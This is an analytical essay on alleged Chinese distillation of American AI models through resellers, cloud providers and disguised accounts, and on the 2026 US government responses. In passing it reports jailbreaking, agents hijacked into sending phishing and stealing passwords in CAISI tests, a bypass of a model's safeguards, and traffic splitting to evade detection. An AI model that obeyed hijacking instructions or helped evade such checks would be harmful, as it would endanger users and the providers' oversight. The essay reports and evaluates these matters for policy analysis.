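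Cloud providers could see nearly everything on their own platforms, but they have promised their customers privacy. CNAS quotes AWS's guarantee that "users' inputs and model outputs are not shared with any model providers". Customers with confidential data, such as a bank that uses Claude to summarise loan files, would be unlikely to accept less. The guarantee also covers customers who are distilling Claude, so Anthropic can't search their requests for the patterns it looks for in its own logs. AWS would have to do the searching, but its privacy commitments may limit how its staff can use the data, and the relevant facts may be spread among its security, abuse and sales teams. Its contracts with Anthropic may also leave it unclear which company is responsible for detecting distillation.

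Cloud providers also have less reason than Anthropic to look for misuse. Anthropic loses if a competitor copies Claude, but AWS, Google Cloud and Azure earn money by selling access to many models. All three offer open-weight models from at least some of the Chinese companies that Anthropic accused.

The February disclosures may not have captured the whole problem. Anthropic said that proxy networks spread their traffic over its own API and third-party clouds, but it did not say whether its count of 16 million exchanges included any on the clouds, or how it would have learned of them. If it counted only exchanges on its own API, the campaigns may have been considerably larger.

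### A campaign split over three hosts

Suppose three companies host the same model, and each raises an alarm when more than 10,000 requests in a day follow the same template. A developer sends 24,000 such requests a day, divided evenly among them. Each host receives only 8,000, so none raises an alarm. If the hosts combined their counts, the total would be well over the threshold.

With the threshold still at 10,000, a joint count across hosts would catch the campaign but not an honest company whose single-template product sends 9,000 requests a day to one host. Lowering each host's threshold to 7,000 would catch both.

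If the three hosts combine their counts, the campaign can still send 10,000 requests a day without setting off an alarm, down from 30,000. Combining the counts also creates a new kind of false alarm. An honest company that sends 4,000 requests a day to each host, in case one breaks down, would now exceed the threshold with 12,000. An alarm is therefore a reason to look at the accounts rather than to close them. The hosts also need a way to recognise a shared template without showing each other their customers' text, and the law may limit what competitors can share.

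### What investigators found in the market

The clearest case of distillation through a reseller is still the network of more than 20,000 accounts that Anthropic described. Anthropic calls such a network a "hydra cluster", because a new account replaces each one that Anthropic bans, and says that the unrelated requests were meant to make detection harder. Qian thinks this misreads the business, because a reseller with thousands of ordinary customers produces mixed traffic whether or not it wants to hide anything, and the market was not built for the laboratories. Both explanations could be true of different resellers. Either way, the mixed traffic makes investigation harder. If Qian is right, closing the channels that laboratories use would leave most of the market in business.

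*Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, an April 2026 report by the House Select Committee on China, found that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had copied One API and New API, two free programs that can be used to run a transfer station, about 11,000 times. The programs make it easy to start a transfer station, but the figure doesn't measure how many are operating, because some people may copy the programs without running them or use them lawfully.

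The committee also described three large operators. CloseAI advertised "model distillation training" as a use for its service and listed the cost of banned accounts among its ordinary expenses. Chatfire supplied more than 70 smaller resellers and handled over $1 million of API use a day. BianXie AI claimed over 20,000 customers and appeared to use accounts connected with American universities. The advertisement for distillation is good evidence that CloseAI wanted that business. The figures and CloseAI's client list, which includes Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, are less certain because they come from the operators' own websites. The committee presents the clients as fact, while CNAS says only that CloseAI claims them. The committee notes that it had not confirmed whether the American providers had traced abuse to each service.

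The committee reported that leading listings for Claude on Taobao showed 50,000 transactions and 7,000 repeat purchases. CNAS also gives the 50,000 figure, but the two reports do not corroborate each other, since the committee took its numbers from Qian's 2025 article, which described a single seller that spring. Many of that seller's reviewers were students. The sales are evidence of consumer demand but provide little evidence about distillation.

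A later scan of the internet by the security company Team Cymru, reported in Markovic (2026), *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, gives a better idea of the market's size. It confirmed 10,867 proxy servers in eight days, and the number later passed 80,000. The first 10,867 were spread over 457 networks, none of which hosted more than about 11% of them, so no single hosting company could shut down much of the trade. Nearly all of these servers ran one of two programs from the same developer, neither of which the committee had named.

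Team Cymru also watched 17 servers that sent traffic directly to Anthropic. The servers uploaded 58 times as much data as they downloaded, which the researchers thought could fit large-scale automated querying. That ratio fits ordinary programming just as well, since coding agents keep resending their task history and often receive only a short answer. The researchers could not read the requests and did not claim to have found distillation.

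Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, surveyed 100 proxy services and found that 40 accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, whose value is tied to a currency such as the dollar. Payments from wallets with suspected Chinese links rose in the days after American companies released new models. The company acknowledges that its data cannot establish why. Ordinary customers curious about a new model would produce much the same pattern, as with MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model.

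### How the discount works, and what the buyer gets

Qian describes three sources of the low prices, which people in the trade compare to getting three meals out of one fish. First, resellers obtain access cheaply by exploiting free trial credit and educational discounts, buying other people's unused allowances, and dividing one flat-rate subscription among many users. Some accounts come from stolen credit cards, though Qian could not establish how many.

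The second is to cheat the customer by passing requests to a cheaper model and labelling the answers as coming from an expensive one. Researchers at CISPA, a German centre for information security, audited 17 proxies and found that this was widespread. Access sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37.00% on a medical test, compared with 83.82% through Google's own API. This affects distillers as well as students, since a Chinese laboratory that chooses its proxy carelessly may pay for a million answers from Claude and receive them from Qwen. A large developer can test for this, but testing costs money and the reseller can change models at any time.

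The third source of income is the customers' conversations. A proxy can keep a copy of each request it forwards and the answer. Records from coding agents are especially valuable for training because they contain real software problems, the steps of a long task and signs of which solutions the user accepted. Some Chinese developers told Qian that reselling access merely attracts customers and that the profit comes from the records.

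If a laboratory buys such records, it can train on Claude's answers without sending Claude a request. Blocking accounts can't prevent this. The programmer who asked the question wanted the answer for a real project, so neither the request nor the account's behaviour resembles distillation. By the time of the sale, Anthropic has already supplied the answer, and closing the account doesn't delete the reseller's copy. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that direct campaigns may be simple enough to stop, but considers purchased conversations a much more elusive problem.

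The extent of this trade is uncertain. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) treats the sale of records to model makers as established, but relies on Qian, who says that systematic harvesting and sale remain unverified. Qian did find several collections of Claude's reasoning, of unclear origin, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. These collections show that such data circulates, but not that proxies recorded it or that a major laboratory trained on it.

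Second-hand conversations also have limits as training material. The buyer can't choose the questions, and will get many routine programming tasks but few that exercise the skills its model lacks. Nor can the buyer use these records to have Claude grade its model's work, since grading requires a new request for every attempt. If the proxy swapped models, the records may also contain another model's answers under Claude's name. A laboratory that needs specific training data would still have reason to run its own distillation campaign.

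### What identity checks can do

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government ID and a live selfie. In *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman listed identity verification among several detection systems. The company had already tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

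Matching a user's face to an identity document makes accounts harder to produce in bulk, because a reseller can invent 20,000 names far more easily than it can find 20,000 faces to match 20,000 documents. The check also makes bans last longer, because a person who loses an account cannot just open another with a new email address. The provider can also connect accounts that share a face or a document, even when nothing else links them.

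But the check establishes only who opened an account, and someone else may be using it. Qian reports that forged documents and deepfakes can defeat some systems, and that agents recruit people in poorer countries to pass the checks in person. The closest published price for such an identity comes from Worldcoin, a project that identifies people by scanning their irises. Traders obtained scans in Cambodia and Kenya and sold them for less than $30 each. At $30 an identity, a network of 20,000 accounts would cost $600,000 to set up. A student reselling a few accounts could not afford that, but it is less than the value of the API use that Chatfire says it handles in a day. The reseller needs another identity whenever the provider bans an account, so identity checks are much more useful to a provider that also detects misuse quickly.

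Anthropic also applies its checks selectively, and Qian could still use Claude from mainland China through a connection in Singapore without having to prove anything. Checks on Anthropic's own customers do not cover people who reach Claude through a cloud provider's account, and they do not affect conversations that a reseller has already recorded.

Uren doubts that disruption can achieve much, because ordinary users fund the resale market and will keep doing so. This is a good reason to expect the market to survive, but higher prices and less reliable access might still hinder distillation, since a campaign needs millions of answers from the right model. However, a well-funded laboratory can afford a price increase more easily than a student can, so tighter checks may drive away the least worrying customers first.

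The checks also burden people outside the dispute. Honest customers have to hand over an identity document and an image of their face, but some have no suitable document, and others have good reason not to share theirs. Students, security researchers and new companies face extra scrutiny because resellers abused the discounts meant for them. Qian is most concerned about the people recruited to pass checks for others. Whoever holds their documents and face scans can reuse them to open bank accounts or make deepfakes, and the person who sold them for a few dollars may be held responsible for the fraud.

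## The White House memorandum of April 2026 and the reasons for calling distillation a threat

Companies can examine their own customers, but they have no power over a reseller in Singapore or a cloud provider's records. On April 23, 2026, the White House offered to help. Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent the heads of federal departments and agencies a memorandum called "Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models" (National Science and Technology Memorandum 4, or NSTM-4).

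### What Kratsios asserted and promised

Kratsios wrote that the government had "information indicating" that foreign entities, mainly based in China, were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil American frontier models. Lokmat Times' *US flags industrial-scale AI model distillation by Chinese firms* (2026) quotes him on the methods: tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection, and jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model ignores its restrictions.

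He was firmer on X, where he wrote that the United States "has evidence" of the campaigns, according to MeriTalk. He published none of that evidence with the memorandum, and Defense One (2026) noted that he named no companies in it. The "tens of thousands" of accounts he mentioned could be Anthropic's 24,000. The government may have had its own intelligence, but outsiders can't tell from the memorandum, so it gives official support to the February accusations without adding evidence for them.

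Kratsios accepted distillation as a legitimate way to make smaller models. He criticised only campaigns that are "surreptitious, unauthorized" and very large, though he offered intelligence and penalties only against foreign actors. *US warns of ‘industrial-scale’ efforts by China to extract AI technology* (Richman, 2026) also quotes his view that there is "nothing open about supposedly open models" derived from malicious exploitation.

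He made four commitments on the administration's behalf:

- It will share information with American AI companies about foreign attempts at large-scale distillation, including the tactics and the actors.
- It will enable companies to coordinate better against these attempts.
- It will work with industry on best practices for detecting the campaigns, limiting them and dealing with the consequences.
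- It will "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

The memorandum took effect at once, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* classes it as a policy statement, not an executive order or a binding regulation, and it came with no sanctions. In June, President Trump issued a firmer instruction, NSPM-11, which directs the military and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from foreign theft, including Chinese distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

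Kratsios and others who want a stronger response argue that distillation is more than a breach of a company's terms of service, which would not ordinarily concern the White House. They say it weakens export controls, spreads models without safeguards, helps the Chinese military and discourages investment.

### Export controls on chips

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, on the theory that a country short of computing power will fall behind in AI. Distillation might undermine these restrictions, because a developer can collect answers from American models and so benefit from the computing power used to train them. According to Asia Times, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, told a hearing in April that Chinese laboratories steal from American models because they lack the chips to develop their own.

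The shortage of chips is real. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Lawfare, 2026), Uren reports that DeepSeek tried and failed to train its V4 model on Huawei's chips, then went back to Nvidia's, which significantly delayed the release. A Chinese technology blogger also blamed a lack of computing power and cash for the model being limited to text.

It is harder to show that distillation makes up for the shortage. The student's developer still needs chips to pre-train a large model and run reinforcement learning. The gap between the two countries' models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security. CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, put the gap at about eight months in the spring of 2026. The gap might be expected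 to shrink if distillation were cancelling out the export controls. But a developer that learns from each American model after its release will always be some months behind, and the gap might have grown without distillation. Reading American research and hiring people who have worked in American laboratories could also produce a steady lag.

The administration's chip policy is awkward for this argument. In January 2026 it approved conditional sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. No H200s had been sold by April 22, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed that to Chinese firms' trouble in getting their own government's approval. If the worry is that distillation substitutes for missing chips, selling China the chips would achieve the same result more directly. Uren criticised Kratsios for leaving export controls out of the memorandum. In *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the Institute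 for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, called for further policy on the link between distillation and chips. These objections are to the policy's inconsistency, and they leave open the possibility that chip sales and distillation both help Chinese developers catch up.

### Lost safeguards

Kratsios wrote that distillation campaigns allow the people behind them to "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models". The laboratory experiments described earlier suggest that protections can also be lost unintentionally, since a student model trained on harmless answers often fails to pick up its teacher's refusals. Anthropic's disclosure contains no sign that anyone tried to remove protections against dangerous uses.

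The US government has tested the safeguards of several Chinese models. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found that the most secure of three DeepSeek models complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

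Results for GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, were much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, and that no publicly available hijacking attack worked on it. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones. However, it never refused when testers gave it ten tasks that required developing a working software exploit step by step, without an openly malicious purpose.

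CAISI is part of the government making the accusation, and Lutnick used its 2025 evaluation to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI has also reported good results for a Chinese model, which makes it more credible. But none of these tests can show that distillation caused the weaknesses, because Chinese developers may have spent less effort on refusals. For GLM-5.2, CAISI also compared a downloaded model running by itself with American models protected by their providers' filters, which distillation could not have copied. To isolate the effect of distillation, someone would have to train the same model with and without a rival's answers, as the small experiments did.

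A more basic difficulty, which CAISI acknowledges, is that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can remove its refusals. Even if DeepSeek had copied Claude's refusals perfectly, a determined criminal could still remove them. The danger comes from publishing the weights of a capable model, and an American open-weight model would pose it too. Distillation adds to the danger mainly by making the published model more capable.

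Kratsios added that distillers can undo the mechanisms that keep American models "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI* argues that the administration wants to put its own political messages into models and call that neutrality. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models. But a company that has to satisfy Chinese censors would have reason to produce such a model even if it had never used Claude.

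### The Chinese military and security services

Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) describes how a copied ability might reach the Chinese armed forces. A few laboratories extract it from American models. Other Chinese developers acquire it from those laboratories' published methods and open weights. It then passes to the military and intelligence services through "military-civil fusion", the Chinese state's policy of putting civilian technology to military use. CNAS adds that the security services keep access to the gains after each generation of models, so blocking later campaigns would not undo them.

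The later steps are easy to believe, since American intelligence agencies judged in 2025 that China almost certainly has a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030, and any army can download an open-weight model. The first step is less certain because, as Just Security concedes, the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular laboratory's work. Its article also does not identify a military system whose abilities anyone has traced to Claude or GPT.

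The Chinese military can use American AI without distillation. An officer could buy access to Claude from a transfer station, as students do, or download an American open-weight model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. For secret work, though, a military would want a model on its own computers, where no American company could read the requests or close the account. When GLM-5.2 came out, CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model in the world. The military value of distillation therefore depends on how much better it makes models like GLM-5.2 than the best alternative the Chinese military could run privately.

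Of the AI abilities for which there are good measurements, hacking has the clearest military use. Representative Bill Huizenga, who sponsored a bill against distillation, cited the "transformative cyber capabilities" of American models as a reason to act (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). In July 2026 a White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). The next day the British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The most damaging use of such a flaw is to run the attacker's own code on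 the victim's machine. K3 never managed this, while the best models did so with an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

If Moonshot did distil Fable, it didn't acquire the most dangerous part of Fable's hacking ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the shortfall. One possible reason is that a distilled model can learn only from answers the original gives, and American companies train and filter their models to withhold help with attacks. The safeguards on the original would then also limit what a copier can take. But Moonshot may equally have had little interest in hacking, or too little computing power to train for it.

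### The investment behind frontier models

IAPS warns that distillation could also weaken the commercial incentive to build frontier models. If one company spends $1 billion to develop a model, and another obtains most of its abilities for $100 million by training on the first model's answers, the second company can charge less and still make a profit. Investors who expect this to happen every time will be less willing to fund the next model.

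Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) agrees that cheap distillation would reduce the return on American companies' enormous investments, and says this is why the companies want their government to step in. The American and Chinese sides disagree over whether governments should protect those returns.

Chinese models have become cheaper relative to their American rivals, but not on every task. In September 2025 CAISI found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. By the spring of 2026, DeepSeek V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven tests. It ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

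Distillation may have little to do with the price. It mainly reduces the cost of developing a model, but the price of an answer also has to cover the cost of running it. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, far from the small, cheap student model that Hinton and his colleagues had in mind. The Fudan article credits DeepSeek's own engineering, such as new designs for attention, the part of a model that relates each token to the others. The university has an obvious sympathy with Chinese developers, but Toner, who does not share it, also told senators that Chinese AI engineers are genuinely innovative.

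It is also unclear how much business American companies have lost. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, though it has doubled every year since 2022, and investors valued the company at $65 billion in July 2026. Revenue understates the effect of open-weight models, because people can use them without paying the developer. For example, the American company Anysphere built Composer 2, a model for its popular programming tool Cursor, on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Anysphere might otherwise have paid an American developer. But the Fudan article puts the cost of training one American frontier model at billions or even tens of billions of dollars, which doesn't suggest that investors have been deterred. Buyers also benefit from lower prices, and Trump said in February 2025, after DeepSeek's first success, that cheaper AI could be good for the United States.

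### How a weaker copy can still be dangerous

Kratsios conceded that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". He closed by warning their makers that anyone who builds on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in the result, as quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. Whether this conflicts with calling the models a serious threat depends on the kind of harm.

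A model that is worse than Claude can still be good enough to do damage if misused. UK AISI and CAISI also tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. If its chance of success were one in ten, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A single success is weak evidence for that rate, and failed attempts had no consequences because the simulated network had no defenders. Even so, the testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own once someone had given it access to their networks.

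Several American models had already completed the same attack more reliably, but their providers can block requests and close accounts, which nobody can do once a model's weights are public. The lag behind American models gives defenders some time to prepare, though perhaps not much, because GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking in June 2026 as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had been in February.

A weaker model can also take customers from a better one if buyers can't easily tell the difference. Kratsios wrote that distilled models "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks", and CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 are consistent with that. According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6, which was then two months old. CAISI's results put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

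| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 90% | 91% |
| Translating programs into another language (PortBench) | 44% | 60% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive) | 32% | 46% |

The difference is small on GPQA, a well-known public test, but much larger on the other three tests, which DeepSeek had left out of its report. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so it could not have picked them to make V4 look bad. But the pattern doesn't show that V4 was distilled. Any developer likes to publish its best scores, and models often do better on public tests that their makers have had time to prepare for.

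The tension is harder to resolve if the fear is that China will overtake the United States. A developer that depends on answers from American models has to wait for each new one, so distillation alone would tend to keep it behind. Unreliable models would also be poorly suited to weapons, which have to work the first time, though a hacker can try again. The two conflicting claims could still both be true if the Chinese military needs only an adequate model, or if developers build on distilled abilities to make their own advances, as CNAS expects. Supporting the second possibility would require evidence that Chinese developers go on to surpass the models they copied.

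### Beijing's answer and the response abroad

The Chinese government rejected the accusation. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, called it groundless on April 24 and said it smeared the achievements of China's AI industry. Liu Pengyu, the spokesman for the embassy in Washington, objected to "unjustified suppression" of Chinese companies and said China takes intellectual property seriously. The embassy also called the allegations "pure slander", according to Uren. These general denials don't address the shared payment methods or the matches with Moonshot's senior staff that Anthropic had described two months earlier.

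The Fudan article makes a fuller case, defending distillation as an accepted industry technique and accusing Washington of double standards. It notes that American researchers made Alpaca and Vicuna using the outputs of OpenAI's models. It also cites Anthropic's agreement to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement is a fair reason to be wary of moral indignation from American companies, but it is irrelevant to whether distillation strengthens the Chinese military or makes hacking easier.

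The defence of the technique also does not address the main complaint, which is about using false accounts to get the answers. The article's example of an American company distilling a Chinese model is a poor parallel for the same reason. Anysphere was slow to admit that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, which was embarrassing. But it started from weights that Moonshot had published for anyone to use, so it did not need disguised accounts to collect answers. The example is also not a case of distillation, because Anysphere trained the published weights further.

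Meanwhile, the State Department took the accusation to other governments. In a cable seen by Reuters, it told American diplomats around the world to raise "concerns over adversaries' extraction and distillation of US AI models" with their hosts. Unlike Kratsios, the State Department named companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It also sent Beijing a démarche, a formal diplomatic protest. According to Just Security, this diplomacy has a practical use because the United States needs other governments' help to act against proxy services outside China.

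Uren thought the promised measures were reasonable and likely to make some difference, but he was unimpressed because they too closely resembled the information sharing and stern letters that the United States had used against 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft. He argued that Chinese laboratories will do everything they can to get around such obstacles because AI is so valuable. He suspected that Kratsios had left out chips because Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping in Beijing in mid-May and a dispute over exports could have disrupted the visit.

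Just Security agreed that the April measures did not yet penalise the laboratories, but saw an advantage in the vague promise to explore penalties, because a threat that the president can carry out, delay or withdraw gives the United States something to bargain with. That works only if Beijing believes the threat, and the history Uren describes gives it some reason not to. Toner worried that the government might focus on distillation and neglect other dangers, such as hackers and disloyal employees stealing weights or research secrets. She therefore preferred measures that help against several threats, such as sharing intelligence and helping companies watch for misuse, and these are close to what Kratsios had promised.

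## The joint advisory of September 2026 and how much Chinese models owe to distillation

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names six Chinese developers and lists American models that each allegedly used. Kratsios had named no companies and published no evidence when he accused foreign entities of distilling American models in April.

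The agencies also made the bolder claim that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these developers' strategy. Shutting the developers out of American models would cripple them if this is true, but only slow them down if distillation is a supplement.

### What the agencies alleged

According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the six companies have extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. Anthropic had already accused four of the six. The other two are Z.ai and StepFun, a developer in Shanghai.

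| Developer | Period | American models named | Alleged use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 | Training R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | 18, including GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5 | Training Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Several Claude models and GPT-5 | Qwen's programming, customer service and image creation |
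| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Several Claude and Gemini models | M2's reasoning and programming |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Nine Claude and GPT-5 models | Step 4's programming and agentic work |
| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The advisory describes mostly familiar routes of access: transfer stations, cloud providers and routing services. The agencies add that developers buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that they singled out StepFun for spreading its work over a pool of employees' accounts. They also repeated Anthropic's February disclosure that MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. Part of the advisory therefore restates what the companies had already made public,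 and it is hard to tell which of the other details come from the agencies' own intelligence.

The agencies write that MiniMax staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for internal software development and tried to trick it into believing it was a MiniMax product. This confirms that MiniMax had access it was not supposed to have, but also that some of its traffic was ordinary programming. Anthropic's figure of 13 million exchanges is therefore a less reliable measure of how much training data MiniMax collected.

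The agencies also say that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". American intelligence analysts are supposed to use "likely" for a probability of 55 to 80%. SecureWorld notes that the agencies infer this awareness and present no direct evidence of state direction, and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the practice as tacitly encouraged but not directed by Beijing. Awareness alone is a weak charge, because newspapers had carried the accusations since February and US officials raised them with Chinese regulators in person in July, so Beijing almost certainly knew by September. It would matter much more if officials had known in 2024 or had helped.

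For American AI companies the agencies recommend three actions:

- Detect suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour. Warning signs include a new account that immediately uses its full allowance, or a personal subscription with the throughput of a large business.
- Subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the answers are worth less as training data.
- Share intelligence among model developers, cloud providers and routing services, so that they can recognise a campaign that no single company sees whole.

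Anthropic already does much of what the first item asks. The third would address campaigns split over several hosts, but SecureWorld points out that the agencies don't say who should convene the companies or what legal protection they would have when they share information.

China's Ministry of Commerce answered the next day. A spokesperson called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American firms use too, and said some of them had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese developers. Like the Foreign Ministry in April, it did not address the false accounts.

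### Teachers that came out after their students

The agencies' list of models that DeepSeek distilled can't be right as it stands. They write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, which Anthropic and OpenAI released in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September. Sonnet 4.5 came out too late even if "mid-2025" includes August.

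The release dates of the student models are an even bigger problem. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but the oldest Claude model on the list, Claude 3.7, came out in February 2025, too late for either to have been distilled from it. Of the twelve listed models, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps "GPT-4 Mini" (if the agencies mean GPT-4o mini) were on sale before R1.

A fairly innocent explanation is that the agencies meant the whole V3 family. DeepSeek kept the old names for updated versions, and released a new R1 in May 2025 and V3.2 that December. In that case, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 could have been among the family's teachers, and only the period would be wrong. The entry for MiniMax also has to be read as including a later version. MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, a month before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, one of M2's alleged teachers, but an update called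 M2.1 came out in December.

The list for Moonshot also looks hastily assembled. CyberScoop counts 18 American models in it, but two of the entries, "Nano Banana" and "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image", are the nickname and official name of the same Google model. Another entry is gpt-oss-20b, which Moonshot could use without disguised accounts because OpenAI published its weights for anyone to download.

None of this clears DeepSeek, because Microsoft's researchers had seen suspicious extraction from OpenAI's API in 2024 and Anthropic traced accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. But the errors do weaken the link between each teacher model and each student model, and the claim about the "core" depends on that link. DeepSeek became famous for R1's reasoning, yet the models on the list that were available before R1 were not reasoning models, and the list omits OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model that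 R1 roughly matched. The advisory is therefore better evidence that DeepSeek used American models than that R1 owed its abilities to them.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's stated cost of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading, because it leaves out the cost of data acquired through distillation. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, credits this figure with convincing markets that a frontier model could be built very cheaply. The figure is certainly partial, as DeepSeek explained in its own technical report that it covered only the official training run and not the earlier research and experiments.

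But the answers themselves would have added little to the $5.6 million. The higher estimate of what DeepSeek took from Claude is 3.75 billion tokens. At Claude Sonnet's 2025 list price of $15 per million output tokens, those would have cost about $56,000, or 1% of that sum. The agencies would have a better argument if they meant what it would have cost DeepSeek to produce equally good data by itself. As SecureWorld notes, they present no independent accounting of costs.

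### Kimi K3

In its most specific accusation, the government says Moonshot distilled Kimi K3 mainly from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Moonshot released K3 on July 16, 2026, according to CSET's annotated translation *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. With 2.8 trillion weights, K3 was the largest open-weight model in the world. It generally beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Moonshot's own tests but trailed Fable 5, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027, according to Fortune (2026).

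Six days later Kratsios accused Moonshot of using distillation to develop K3, writing on X: "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). He also said that Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation of American models. In September the three agencies repeated the charge, writing that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3.

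Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, replied that Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, so Moonshot would have had to research, distil, train and release a frontier model in 15 days, which would be a Guinness world record. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported the reply in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

The joke depends on the wrong date. July 1 was the day after Anthropic announced that the US government had lifted its temporary export controls on Fable, which it had imposed after Amazon researchers found a way round the model's safeguards, as Fortune reports. People had been using the model before then. By June 15 the developer lordx64 (2026) had posted *Qwable-v1* on Hugging Face, a small model labelled as trained on Fable 5's answers. Moonshot therefore had at least a month.

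A month is enough time to collect a new teacher's answers and fine-tune on them, as lordx64's model suggests, but too short to pre-train a model of 2.8 trillion weights on those answers and finish its post-training. Lambert judged in *How distillation is used today* that Fable 5 probably had no impact on K3 as a teacher. In Lambert's account, a developer trains a model to imitate a stronger model's answers near the beginning of post-training, then has to generate and filter more examples and run a great deal of reinforcement learning before the result performs anything like K3.

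Older Claude models are much more plausible teachers. For Moonshot, the agencies also list Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, both available since 2025. Anthropic had counted 3.4 million exchanges by Moonshot before February 2026, months before Fable was released as a product. K3 quite possibly owes something substantial to older Claude models and almost nothing to Fable. In that case, Kratsios would be right that Moonshot used distillation but wrong about which model it distilled.

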